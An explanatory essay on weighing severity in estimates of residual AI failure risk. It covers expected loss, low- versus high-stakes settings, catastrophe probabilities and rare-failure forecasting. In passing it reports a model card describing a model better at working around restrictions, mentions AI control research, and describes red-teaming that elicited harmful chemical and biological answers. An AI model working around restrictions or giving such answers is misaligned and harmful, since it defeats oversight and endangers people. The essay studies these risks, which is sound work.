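# Weighing severity in estimates of remaining AI failure risk when harm is heavy-tailed

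## Why the number of remaining flaws does not measure the remaining risk

Testing and repair leave some flaws in an AI system, including a few that developers know about and have accepted and others that nobody has found yet. The remaining danger is commonly called residual risk, and anyone who approves a release, writes an insurance policy or connects the system to a payments account needs some estimate of it. The most readily available number is usually a count of bugs or failed test cases. Counts are a poor guide because flaws differ in how often users encounter them and can differ even more in how much harm follows, so a single flaw can carry more risk than a thousand others combined.

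### The terms and the formula

A flaw is a lasting property of an AI system that causes a failure whenever certain inputs or circumstances occur. For example, if a customer-service agent misreads dates written in the American order, that is a flaw, and each refund it wrongly denies as a result is a failure. A flaw's reach probability is the chance that a randomly chosen real use of the system triggers it. Exposure is the number of uses that a risk estimate covers, where a use may be a query, an action, an hour of operation or a mile of driving.

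Severity is the size of the harm a failure would cause, measured on a scale where twice the number means twice the harm. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposal for evaluating deployed AI systems, calls for such a scale and gives currency, hours of outage and persons affected as examples. A ranking from "low" to "critical" is not enough, because it doesn't show how many times worse a critical failure is than a low one.

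With p for reach probability and s for average severity, the expected loss per use is a sum over all the flaws that remain:

expected loss per use = p₁ × s₁ + p₂ × s₂ + … = Σ pᵢ × sᵢ

Multiplying the expected loss per use by the exposure gives the expected loss for a month or for a whole fleet. If the probability is per use and the damage is in dollars, the expected loss is in dollars per use. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a textbook page for engineers, uses probabilities per year and damage in euros, so its result is in euros per year.

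A failure does not always cause harm. Srivastava treats the two as separate events and splits expected loss into the chance of a failure, the chance that the failure gets past the controls and does harm, and the average size of that harm. In the formula above, s is the product of the last two. If a flaw makes an agent send mistaken $1,000 payments and a human reviewer catches nine in ten of them, the flaw's severity is $100 per failure. The sum over flaws leaves out harm that occurs without a failure, through misuse or behaviour the designers intended.

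### Three questions about one system

How many flaws remain, how likely the next use is to fail, and how much harm to expect are separate questions, and people can easily mistake an answer to one for an answer to another. An example with invented numbers shows how much the answers can differ.

Suppose an AI agent that handles payments has two flaws left. Flaw A causes a $100 loss once in 1,000 uses, which adds 0.001 × $100 = $0.10 to the expected loss per use. Flaw B causes a $10 million loss once in 1,000,000 uses, which adds 0.000001 × $10,000,000 = $10.

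| State of the system | Flaws left | Failures per million uses | Expected loss per use |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 2 | 1,001 | $10.10 |
| Flaw A repaired | 1 | 1 | $10.00 |
| Flaw B repaired | 1 | 1,000 | $0.10 |

Suppose a system has two flaws, A and B. Flaw B is one-thousandth as likely to be reached as flaw A, but its severity is 100,000 times greater, so it contributes 100 times as much expected loss. Repairing A removes 99.9% of the failures but only about 1% of the expected loss, while repairing B barely changes the failure rate but removes 99% of the expected loss. One flaw remains after either repair, but the remaining expected loss is 100 times greater if that flaw is B.

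Testing would probably not reveal this. If testers run the agent 10,000 times on realistic inputs, they should see flaw A about ten times, but there is roughly a 99% chance that they never see flaw B. They would then estimate the loss at about ten cents a use, which is about a hundred times too low, even though their arithmetic is correct. The likely loss also depends on how much the agent is used. Over those 10,000 uses, the company most likely loses about $1,000. Over a hundred million uses, it should expect flaw B to cause harm about a hundred times, costing around a billion dollars.

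### What a count can do

Software engineers had reasons to distrust fault counts long before AI agents were deployed. Fenton and Neil (1999), in *Software metrics*, cite a 1984 finding by Adams that a small proportion of the latent faults in a system causes most of its failures in operation. They also describe a study by Fenton and Ohlsson of two releases of a large commercial system with many hundreds of modules. In both releases, almost all the faults found in testing before release were in modules that later showed almost no faults in operation. A plausible explanation is that some modules were tested more thoroughly than others. Thorough testing finds faults so that they can be removed, while a low count may only mean that a module was barely tested. Fenton and Neil had no data on testing effort to check this, and they do not claim that the result holds for other systems. Still, the result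 gives a reason not to treat a long list of known bugs as a sign of danger, or a short one as a sign of safety.

Nobody observes the number of remaining flaws, either. *Some Aspects of a Software Reliability Problem* (2020) notes that people see only the failures that errors cause. Some errors stay hidden through years of operation, while a single error can make a program fail on every input.

The number of flaws in a program may not be a definite quantity. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) observes that programmers identify a fault by the change that fixes it, and that many different changes would fix the same failures. Two teams debugging the same program may therefore list different faults. For this reason, Frankl and colleagues work with failure regions, which are sets of inputs on which the program fails and for which one change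 to the program eliminates the failures.

Expected loss is less sensitive to how flaws are divided. If one team counts flaw B as one flaw and another splits it into two, each with half the reach probability and the same severity, the count rises by one but the expected loss stays at $10 per use.

A count can still be useful. *A Survey of Software Reliability Models* (2013) describes a theory by Bishop and Bloomfield that turns the number of faults into a ceiling on the failure rate. If a fault causes failures at a rate of λ per hour and developers remove it the first time it causes one, the chance that it survives t hours of use is exp(−λt). Its average contribution to the failure rate after that time is therefore λ × exp(−λt). A fault with a high rate has almost certainly been removed by then, and one with a very low rate contributes little even if it remains. The contribution is largest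 when λ = 1/t, where it equals 1/(e × t), with e ≈ 2.718. A program that started with N faults therefore has an average failure rate of at most N/(e × t) after t hours. For 100 faults and 10,000 hours of use, the ceiling is about 0.0037 failures per hour, or one failure in 272 hours.

The theory assumes that the number of faults at the start is known, that the pattern of use stays the same, and that removing one fault does not change how often the others cause failures. *Some Aspects of a Software Reliability Problem* disputes the last assumption, arguing that errors can compensate for each other, so a program may work worse after a repair.

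Even if every assumption holds, the ceiling limits only how often failures happen. To get a ceiling on loss, we must multiply it by the largest severity any of the faults could have. If that is $10 million, the 100 faults in the example give a limit of roughly $37,000 an hour, which is too loose to guide decisions. If nobody can name a largest severity, the calculation gives no limit on loss.

### Why the failure rate is not enough either

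The failure rate is a better measure than the number of flaws because it gives more weight to flaws that often cause failures. Frankl and colleagues judge testing methods by how reliable the program is after repair. They show that a method that is better at finding failures can leave the program less reliable if the failures it finds rarely occur in real use. But they note in a footnote that they measure a bug's importance only by its contribution to unreliability, not by the consequences of failure. They suggest applying their results separately to classes of failure with a given severity.

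That footnote matters for an argument they report from advocates of testing under realistic use, who say that such testing finds the remaining failures with probabilities "in proportion to their seriousness". This is true if a serious failure means a frequent one. It is badly wrong for the payments agent, because realistic testing is a thousand times more likely to hit flaw A than flaw B on any given run, yet flaw B accounts for 99% of the expected loss.

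Among software testers, the term "residual risk" can also leave out severity and refer only to a probability. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, discusses fuzzing, the automatic testing of programs with large numbers of generated inputs. He defines the residual risk after a fuzzing campaign finds no vulnerability as the probability that the next generated input exposes one, and he estimates it with methods from ecology. His opening case is the certification of medical devices, and he mentions published attacks on an implanted defibrillator that let an attacker control when it shocks the heart. A flaw of that sort and a flaw that merely restarts the device would count equally towards the probability he estimates.

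Engineers who write safety standards use the term more broadly. IEC's *residual risk* (2013), an entry in the International Electrotechnical Commission's vocabulary, defines it as "risk remaining after protective measures have been taken" and separates what remains after the designer's measures from what remains after the user's. For an AI system, the developer's repairs would count as the designer's measures, and a customer's spending limits and approval steps as the user's. Definitions also differ on whether unknown dangers count. IADC's *Residual Risk*, a lexicon page from the drilling industry, reproduces an oil and gas definition that covers only "assessed risk", along with an information-security standard whose note allows for unidentified risk. A developer using the narrower definition could in good faith report a low residual risk for the payments agent if nobody had yet found flaw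 B.

The meaning of "residual risk" therefore depends on how "risk" is defined. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, notes that risk can simply mean the probability that a system fails within a given time, but that a quantitative analysis also computes the consequences. The EU's AI Act also includes consequences, defining risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity (European Commission, *Article 3*).

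### Scenarios, likelihoods and consequences

Much of this way of thinking goes back to a paper from the nuclear industry, *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981). The paper proposed that a risk analysis answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each scenario forms a triplet with its probability and its damage, and the risk is the complete set of triplets. For the payments agent, the set has two triplets, one for each flaw.

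Kaplan and Garrick would have objected to stopping at the figure of $10.10. They call the phrase "risk is probability times consequence" misleading and prefer "probability and consequence", because the product makes a rare disaster equal to a frequent nuisance. For example, a flaw C that strikes once in ten uses and costs $100 each time would have an expected loss of $10 per use, the same as flaw B. A company would encounter flaw C on the first day and could budget for it, but it might run for a year before flaw B struck and bankrupted it.

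Kaplan and Garrick replace the single number with a curve. The analyst sorts the scenarios by damage and adds up the probabilities, starting from the most damaging. Each point on the curve gives the chance of a loss at least that large. For the payments agent, the chance that one use costs $100 or more is 1,001 in a million, and the chance that it costs $10 million or more is 1 in a million. The expected loss is the mean of this curve. When the probabilities are themselves uncertain, Kaplan and Garrick call for a family of curves. They accept that an analyst can reduce the curves to one number to make a comparison, but with "a great loss of information".

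It seems right to keep both expected loss and the curve. Expected loss ranks flaws, which helps in choosing which of two to repair first, but deciding whether the company can survive the worst case requires the curve.

Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, a large American assessment of nuclear power plants published in 1975, argued that any list of scenarios is finite and that the ones to worry about are those nobody has thought of. The objection applies equally to AI. Kaplan and Garrick conceded the point and added an "other" category to the list for everything not yet imagined. Analysts can then estimate the probability of this category, using the evidence that nothing in it has happened so far. Kaplan and Garrick offer no comparable method for estimating the severity of the unknown scenarios, which is harder to estimate than their likelihood if the worst scenario is among them.

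### Heavy-tailed harm

How much severity matters in practice depends on how unequal the harms are. If every failure of a transcription program takes its user about a minute to correct, the expected loss is the failure rate times one minute. The failure rate is a good measure of risk whenever failures are similarly severe.

Harm is heavy-tailed when extreme cases are frequent enough that a few of them can make up much of the total. Wealth follows this pattern, so the richest person in a full stadium may own more than everyone else there combined, whereas even the tallest adds almost nothing to the crowd's total height. Failures with heavy-tailed harm are hard to learn from because most samples contain only ordinary cases. The average loss looks small and steady until a single loss exceeds all the previous ones combined. An AI agent with access to money, email or production software could plausibly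 have failures of this kind, since the access that allows small mistakes also allows enormous ones.

Anthropic judged its 2026 model Claude Mythos Preview to be better behaved than its earlier models but probably riskier. The system card, the document in which a developer reports its tests of a model, calls Mythos Preview the best-aligned model the company had released, meaning roughly that its conduct came closest to what its developers intended. According to the passage in *excerpts and notes on mythos model card*, the company also believed that it "likely poses the greatest alignment-related risk of any model we have released". The forum post *claude mythos preview system card* reproduces another passage, which reports that failures were rare but that some of the actions involved were "quite concerning", and that staff had come to use the model more broadly and with less supervision. Anthropic's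 separate risk report adds that the model is more capable than any before it, and better at working around restrictions. These are a developer's qualitative judgements of its own product, but they are at least consistent with each other when the estimate of risk includes severity. Expected loss can rise even if the chance of failure per use falls, because each failure can do more damage and people give the system more work.

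## Deciding whether failures average out or one is enough

Expected loss is a sufficient basis for a decision only if the people who bear the losses can absorb some bad luck. Suppose an AI agent takes 10 million actions and fails once in a million, so that about ten failures are expected. If each costs $100, the total will be around $1,000, and it will matter little whether there are six failures or fourteen. If a single failure is enough to cause a catastrophe, the chance of catastrophe is 99.995%, even though the failure rate and the number of actions are the same. Anyone estimating the remaining risk therefore has to decide first whether to estimate the average loss or the chance that a certain kind of failure happens at all.

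AI safety researchers call a setting low-stakes when only average behaviour matters and high-stakes when a single action can do unacceptable harm. The distinction comes mainly from Paul Christiano, who proposed in 2021 to work on the low-stakes case first because he could define it precisely and did not know how to do the same for catastrophes.

### Low-stakes settings

In Christiano's informal definition, a situation is low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of the system's decisions. We care only about its average behaviour over a period much longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain it. A program that recommends films fits this definition, but an AI system that could quickly seize resources or corrupt its own training does not, because retraining would come too late to help.

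The formal definition uses three quantities. The first, ρ (rho), is the largest difference that any one decision can make to the total value achieved, supposing that the system behaves well in every later decision. The delay before retraining is k, counted in decisions, so that developers can train the system on everything up to decision t before it makes decision t + k. T is the total number of decisions. The goal is to achieve almost as much value as an aligned system would, with a shortfall of at most

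O(ρ × k × √T)

where O(…) stands for "no more than some constant times". Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, use the same bound in arguing that a company could safely give research work to an AI agent.

Failures average out because the limit on the total shortfall grows with the square root of the number of decisions, so the limit per decision shrinks. With ρ = $100, k = 100 and the unknown constant set to 1, the shortfall over a million decisions is at most $100 × 100 × √1,000,000 = $10 million, or $10 per decision. Over 100 million decisions, it is at most $100 million, or $1 per decision.

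If ρ is $10 million, the loss from flaw B in the payments agent, the bound for a million decisions becomes $1 trillion, which is worthless as a guarantee. The 100 decisions before the first retraining could alone lose $1 billion. The bound is therefore informative only when ρ × k, roughly the damage the system can do before retraining takes effect, is small compared with the total value at stake.

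This calculation doesn't use the reach probability of flaw B, because ρ depends on what a single decision can do, however unlikely that decision is. A $100 limit on each payment would therefore bring the agent much closer to a low-stakes setting without making it any more reliable.

### Why retraining makes the average sufficient

If no small set of decisions matters much, developers don't have to foresee every difficult situation. Suppose suppliers start sending a new kind of invoice. The payments agent makes some minor mistakes, the developers retrain it on the new invoices, and it improves. Such a change in inputs, called distributional shift, is normally a serious obstacle to trusting test results, but in a low-stakes setting the total harm from it stays small.

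Christiano's more formal argument compares the value that the system actually achieves with the value it would have achieved by deciding well throughout. Write Uₜ(y) for the value we expect if the system gives output y at decision t and behaves well from then on. Making the actual decision 5 and behaving well afterwards is the same as arriving at decision 6 and choosing well there, so U₅(actual) equals U₆(good). If we add up the gaps between the good and the actual decision at every step, the terms in the middle cancel, and what remains is the whole shortfall:

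total shortfall = Σ [Uₜ(good decision) − Uₜ(actual decision)]

The long-run problem is now a sum of single-decision gaps, each at most ρ. Online learning theory, the study of systems that learn while in use, has methods that keep such a sum from growing faster than √T. One is stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network by many small corrections.

The proof works only for convex losses, where the measure of error is shaped like a bowl and small steps downhill lead to the lowest point. Neural networks don't have convex losses, so the proof doesn't cover the systems that people want to apply it to. Christiano concedes this, but replies that where gradient descent fails to find the best model, it also holds back the aligned system in the comparison, so the fair standard is the best model that training can find. He adds that the experiments he knows of broadly agree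 with the theory and that he would change his mind if others did not. His expectation seems reasonable, but it isn't guaranteed to hold, and a safety argument that relies on the bound should include that caveat.

For risk estimates, a different assumption may matter more. The argument supposes that trainers can score each decision correctly. Buhl and colleagues drop this assumption and get a bound with a second term:

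O(ρk√T + ρε′T)

Here ε′ (epsilon prime) is an upper limit on the share of cases that the system still gets wrong after training has reduced errors as far as possible. The second term grows in proportion to T, so its average per decision does not shrink with longer use. If ρ is $100 and ε′ is one in a thousand, that average can be as high as ten cents however long the system runs. If trainers score a mistake as a success, retraining will preserve the flaw that caused it.

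### High-stakes settings

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, describe high-stakes settings as those "where a single failure could be catastrophic". This description doesn't specify what counts as a catastrophe. The nonprofit Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* defines catastrophic behaviour as behaviour that must never occur in the real world. Its toy example is a powerful engineering assistant that reads a project description and suggests an action. The users want help with many projects, but the assistant must never suggest an action that leads to large-scale harm, such as building a doomsday device.

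In the example, developers have a detector with a reasonable chance of recognising any such suggestion. They can use it during training, but running it on every suggestion afterwards would cost too much. Blocking a suggestion might also be dangerous if an emergency left no safe alternative. Developers therefore need to estimate the probability that a project description, drawn from a stated distribution, leads to a suggestion the detector would flag. Training for good average performance may do little to control this probability, because a fall from one in a million to one in a billion would hardly change the assistant's average score. The Alignment Research Center is looking for ways to estimate such probabilities without having to find any harmful examples.

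Over a whole deployment, the target becomes the chance of at least one catastrophe. If each action has probability p of causing one, it has probability 1 − p of passing safely, and n actions all pass safely with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Hence

chance of at least one = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is one in a million, the chance of at least one failure is about 1% over 10,000 actions, 63% over a million and 99.995% over 10 million. Tests would probably miss flaw B, but a failure that tests miss can still become likely in use because, as the Alignment Research Center points out, AI systems typically spend more time in use than in training.

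The formula can also be solved for p. To keep the chance of a catastrophe below 1% over 10 million actions, p has to be about one in a billion, which engineers would call nine nines of reliability because 99.9999999% of actions must be safe. Interviewed by Filan (2022) in *17 - Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Ziegler said that academic work on robustness usually stops far short of such figures. His team used descriptions of new injuries as a harmless stand-in for catastrophe and trained a filter to stop a story-writing program from producing them. They had hoped for many nines, and he called the results a little disappointing.

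The formula assumes that p is the same for every action. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) gives a more general version. It multiplies the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step, given that none has happened earlier. The product is the overall chance of avoiding catastrophe, even if the steps depend on each other.

Their paper also shows why the high-stakes target is harder to meet than the usual one in online learning, which only requires the average shortfall per step to shrink to zero. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 1/2 at the first action, 1/3 at the second, 1/4 at the third, and so on. After 99 actions, the chance of having avoided catastrophe is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × 99/100, or 1%. After 9,999 actions it is 0.01%, even though the average risk per action has dropped below a tenth of a percent. So a system can get safer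 with every action and still be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. Plaut and his co-authors therefore require the difference between the system's and a human mentor's overall chances of avoiding catastrophe to shrink to zero.

Retraining after failures can't achieve this, because the first failure may leave no chance to retrain. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, illustrate the difficulty with a choice they call "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever, and a system that has tried neither cannot tell which is which. They let the system ask a mentor when a situation is unfamiliar. The 2024 paper proves that asking for help is not enough in general, because in the worst case a system either keeps asking or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. The positive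 results in both papers depend on further assumptions, including that what is safe in one situation is probably safe in a similar one.

AI control research studies how to use AI systems safely even if they might act against their users' interests. It also treats the high-stakes case as one where a single action causes catastrophe. *Low-stakes Control* (Hebbar, 2025) contrasts this with cases where many small actions together cause the damage.

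### Who decides what must never happen

Whether a failure is catastrophic in the Alignment Research Center's sense is a value judgement. The organisation gives the destruction of all life on Earth as an example of a catastrophe, and says a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian would be undesirable but not catastrophic. In an earlier post, *learning with catastrophes* (2016), Christiano defined a catastrophe differently, as an event that we are not willing to let happen even once. His example is a self-driving car that speeds up to 65 miles per hour in a residential area and hits a pedestrian. Both papers by Plaut and his co-authors use the word for any irreparable harm, including serious medical errors and discriminatory sentencing.

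These definitions lead to different estimates for the same system. Under the narrowest, a car maker could include pedestrian deaths in the expected loss, along with dented bumpers. Christiano's 2016 definition would require a separate estimate of the chance of at least one pedestrian death. With a large enough fleet, that chance will be close to 100% for any car anyone can build, and for human drivers too. So "never" can't be a literal standard for harms that society already accepts at some rate. It makes more sense for harms that would end a company or do far worse, and whoever makes the estimate should name those harms before calculating.

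*Learning with catastrophes* suggests a practical compromise of judging a system by both the probability of a catastrophic failure and its performance if none occurs. For the payments agent, the company could record flaw A as an expected loss of ten cents per use and flaw B as a chance of at least one $10 million loss. A large bank might reasonably include both flaws in its expected loss.

### Small harms that add up

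A system can be unsafe even when each decision is low-stakes, as Christiano himself points out. He imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of small steps spread over thousands of days. Every decision is low-stakes, but if people can't understand what the AI systems are doing, the situation can deteriorate piece by piece until it is very bad.

This doesn't contradict his bound, because Uₜ counts all the later effects of a decision, including slow ones. But it is crucial that the trainers can recognise those effects. If they can't, the harm belongs in the second term of Buhl and colleagues' bound, and retraining does not reduce that term.

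*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) draws a similar distinction between the usual picture of a single decisive event and an accumulative one, where smaller harms build up until they pass critical thresholds. Thresholds are hard to capture in a formula that adds up losses. A company with $5 million in reserve can survive ten wrong payments of $100, but 50,000 of them would use up the reserve. The last few payments would do much more harm than the earlier ones, even though they are the same size.

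*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) takes the objection further, because there may be no individual failures to count. It describes someone who repeatedly asks an AI assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic and acceptable, but together the replies may make it harder for the person to consider any other view. The paper presents this as an illustration, not as evidence that it happens, and its case rests largely on research into social media. The argument is a good reason to doubt that a score for single outputs covers all the harm, but it doesn't estimate how much is missing. The paper also warns that an average can hide a group of badly affected users, for example if an assistant helped most people a little and harmed a few a great deal.

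### A range of stakes

Most deployments fall somewhere between "no few decisions matter" and "one is enough". Buhl and colleagues handle this by asking for the smallest number of bad actions that would cause an unacceptable outcome, which they call Z. A high-stakes setting is one where Z is 1. Returning to the agent that we expect to fail ten times in 10 million actions, and assuming that failures are independent, the chance of disaster depends heavily on Z:

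| Failures needed for disaster (Z) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.995% |
| 10 | 54% |
| 20 | 0.3% |
| 30 | about 1 in 4 million |

Raising the number of failures needed from 10 to 30 lowers the chance of reaching it from about one half to very close to zero. But the low figures depend on failures being independent. If one shared flaw makes many copies fail together, known as common-cause failure, thirty failures may be almost as likely as one. Buhl and colleagues therefore say that their argument works only if each run of the agent is isolated from the others. They also assume that every error has the worst possible result, because they have no good way to tell which errors would be harmless.

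Their example is an agent that does research in an offline data centre. They consider this setting plausibly low-stakes, partly because the agent has few ways to affect the outside world and because regular resets limit how many actions can build on each other. They doubt the same would be true of the most dangerous superhuman systems. In a high-stakes setting, two of their four main claims fail: that a small error rate is tolerable, and that continued training will keep the rate small.

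Stakes therefore depend on the deployment as much as on the model. Participants in a workshop funded by the US National Science Foundation agreed that the same action can be a minor inconvenience in one place and a catastrophe in another (*Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI*, 2025). A robot that spills water in a laboratory does less harm than one that spills it in the home of a person who needs assistance. The participants also compared one bad driver with a fleet of autonomous vehicles that all make the same unsafe choice.

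Fleets differ from single agents partly because they make more decisions before retraining, which raises Christiano's k. If one agent makes 100 decisions a day and retraining takes ten days, k is 1,000, and with ρ at $100 the damage before retraining is at most $100,000. With 10,000 copies, each decision is no more dangerous, but k rises to 10 million and the limit to $1 billion.

Time matters as well as the number of actions. A commenter on a post by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, points out that a single action can be catastrophic and still leave plenty of time to catch it. The commenter's examples include badly insecure code that rarely runs. The outcome depends on whether someone notices the problem before the harm becomes irreversible.

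Suppose the payments agent's bank holds every $10 million transfer for two days, and reviewers catch nine in ten of the mistaken ones in that time. The chance of an irreversible loss falls from one in a million actions to one in 10 million. Over 10 million actions, the chance of at least one such loss is still 63%. To bring it down to 1%, the reviewers would have to catch 999 in 1,000 mistaken transfers. A delay can move a deployment a long way towards the low-stakes end, but only if detection during the delay is very reliable.

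### Questions for placing a deployment

A single deployment can have failures at both ends of the range, so it is best to ask these questions separately about each kind of failure.

- What is the most harm that one action could do, given the system's permissions and not just its usual tasks? For the payments agent, this is the largest payment it can send without approval.
- How many failures would it take to cause a loss that nobody would accept, and could one flaw produce all of them?
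- Can anyone undo the harm, and at what cost? A bank can sometimes recall a payment, but a hospital can't take back a fatal dose.
- How long does the harm take to become permanent, and how often do people notice the failure before then?
- How many actions will all the copies together take before developers can correct a flaw?
- Would the people who score the system's decisions recognise this harm if they saw it, or does it become visible only across many decisions?
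- Who would bear the losses, and how large a total could they survive?

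## Estimating how often a remaining flaw will be triggered

Both the average loss and the chance of a catastrophe depend on how often real use will trigger each remaining flaw. If a flaw has caused several failures in realistic testing, dividing the number of failures by the number of runs gives an estimate of its reach probability. Ten failures in 10,000 runs, for example, give an estimate of about one in 1,000. Estimation is harder for flaws that have appeared once or never, such as flaw B in the payments agent. Statisticians and AI researchers have several ways to estimate such probabilities from tests much smaller than the deployment, but each leaves something out.

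### Learning from failures seen only once

The Good–Turing estimate, which dates from 1953 and owes its name to I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gives the missing mass, the total reach probability of every kind of failure that testing has not yet shown:

missing mass ≈ (kinds of failure seen exactly once) / (number of tests)

Suppose testers run a customer-service agent 10,000 times on realistic requests and find eight kinds of failure, three of which appear only once. The estimate is 3/10,000, so about three in every 10,000 further uses should produce a new kind of failure.

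Failures seen once are informative because a flaw rare enough to appear once could easily have stayed hidden. A flaw with reach probability p stays hidden through n tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so on average it adds p(1 − p)ⁿ to the missing mass. It appears exactly once with probability np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, and dividing by n gives its average contribution to the estimate, p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. The two amounts differ by a factor of 1 − p, which is close to 1 for a rare flaw. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh, 2017) reports an earlier result that, summed over all flaws, the averages differ by at most 1/n.

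A single estimate can still be far from the true value. Rajaraman and colleagues derive a formula for the typical error, which gives about 0.00026 for the customer-service agent. That is almost as large as the estimate of 0.0003, as one would expect when the estimate is based on three events.

How much an error in the estimate matters depends on the severity of the failures it misses. Suppose 10,000 runs of the payments agent show flaw A about ten times and no other failures. No kind of failure appears exactly once, so the estimated missing mass (the total probability of failures not yet seen) is zero. The true value is only one in a million, but it comes from flaw B, which accounts for nearly all the expected loss. Tests that never show a failure can support an upper limit on its probability, but a best guess of zero is no use here.

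For severe failures we therefore want an estimate with a small relative error, such as 20% rather than a factor of a thousand. *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (Ayed, Battiston and colleagues, 2018) gives a new proof that no method can achieve this for every distribution, even with unlimited tests. The Good–Turing estimate achieves it if the probabilities of the different kinds fall off slowly, roughly as a power of their rank, because there are then always many rare kinds to see once. It can fail if the probabilities fall off exponentially.

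Even in the favourable case, the error can shrink slowly. With n tests, the relative error is roughly proportional to n^(−a/2), where a lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when the probabilities fall more slowly. If a is 0.5, halving the error takes sixteen times as many tests. Testers who rely on the method for rare, severe failures are assuming that their system's flaws follow the favourable pattern, and the tests may give them little evidence of whether that is true.

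The estimate also depends on how testers sort failures into kinds. If an agent makes ten mistaken payments to ten suppliers, one tester may record a single kind seen ten times, which adds nothing to the estimate. Another may record ten kinds seen once each, which adds ten to the numerator. Unlike expected loss, missing mass can change a lot depending on the categories used, so testers should choose the categories before they look at the results.

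### Software testing as a survey of species

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies this reasoning to fuzzing. It compares a fuzzer to an ecologist surveying insects in a rainforest. Each generated input is an insect, and its species is defined by the path it takes through the program and whether the program crashes. Ecologists use the number of species they have caught only once to estimate what share of the insects belongs to species they have not caught yet.

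His main example is a fuzzer called AFL running on libjpeg-turbo, a library that browsers use to read images. After 12 hours, AFL had generated 63.6 million inputs, and 447 paths had occurred exactly once. The estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was therefore about seven in a million. After 24 hours, there were 95 such paths among 124.8 million inputs, and the estimate fell to about 0.8 in a million. AFL kept running for a week and found no crash.

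Böhme calls this figure the residual risk, although it counts new paths rather than new crashes. It is an upper bound on the chance of a first crash, because a first crash would belong to a new species. Testers of an AI agent could try to get a similar bound by recording kinds of behaviour, such as sequences of tool calls, as well as kinds of failure. The bound would hold only if they could recognise a harmful action when it happened. Otherwise a $10 million mistake made through the usual steps would look like an ordinary payment.

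Böhme notes that his claims hold only for inputs that AFL can generate from its starting files and its rules for altering them. Real users may send different inputs, or the same ones in different proportions, so the result is a reach probability only if the tests resemble real use.

AFL also breaks the method's assumption that tests are independent, because it builds new inputs from old ones that reached new parts of the program. Böhme ran it on six programs for a total of 8.2 months and found that the estimates still became more accurate as inputs accumulated. But the adaptation can make a related forecast inaccurate. Ten minutes into the libjpeg-turbo run, he projected that AFL would have reached 71.7% of the program's statements five minutes later. It reached 83.3%, because its search had suddenly found a new part of the program.

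### Forecasting the worst query

Language models normally choose their words partly at random, so the same query can get a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls the chance that a given query produces an unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. A query that gets a safe answer in one test might get a harmful one once in 1,000 attempts, and testers can measure that rate.

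The reach probability of a failure combines elicitation probabilities with how often people send each query:

reach probability = Σ (query's share of real use) × (query's elicitation probability)

If a particular question makes up one in 10,000 uses, and the model answers it harmfully one time in 1,000, that question adds one in 10 million to the reach probability.

Jones and colleagues mainly forecast the highest elicitation probability among a large number of future queries. They measure the elicitation probability p of each test query and convert it to a score, −log(−log p). They then fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Extending the line gives a forecast for shares too small to appear in the test, such as one query in 90,000.

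The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel distribution, for which the highest scores fall approximately on a line. They motivate this choice by analogy with how language models improve with training, so it has to be judged mainly by whether the forecasts work.

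This simplified example uses two points instead of ten. In a test of 1,000 queries, the top 1% have elicitation probabilities of at least 10⁻⁴, and the worst query reaches 10⁻³. On a Gumbel line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the exponent by the same factor, here three quarters. The worst of 10,000 queries should then reach about 10^(−2.25), or 0.6%, and the worst of 100,000 about 10^(−1.7), or 2%. The developers should therefore expect 100,000 queries to include one that fails about 2% of the time, even though no query in the test failed more than 0.1% of the time.

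Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a version of Claude that doesn't refuse requests write 100,000 queries aimed at getting an answer to each question, then measured how likely four Anthropic models were to produce a particular harmful sentence in reply. They used evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

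The forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the researchers used 900 queries to make forecasts for 90,000. They also fitted a log-normal model, which uses the average and spread of all the scores instead of only the ten highest. It underestimated the worst query 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give developers false confidence, although Jones and colleagues note that an unbiased method would underestimate half the time.

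The forecasts were off by 1.7 powers of ten on average, a factor of about 50. If 72% of them were off by less than one power of ten, the other 28% must have been off by more than three on average, a factor of over 1,000. An expected loss calculated from such a forecast would be wrong by the same factor.

The same paper forecasts the chance that at least one of n queries produces the behaviour when the model answers each query once. This chance can be high even if no query is especially dangerous, because small chances add up over many queries. Its forecasts from 1,000 queries for simulated deployments of up to 500,000 queries were off by 1.3 orders of magnitude on average, compared with 2.5 for the log-normal model.

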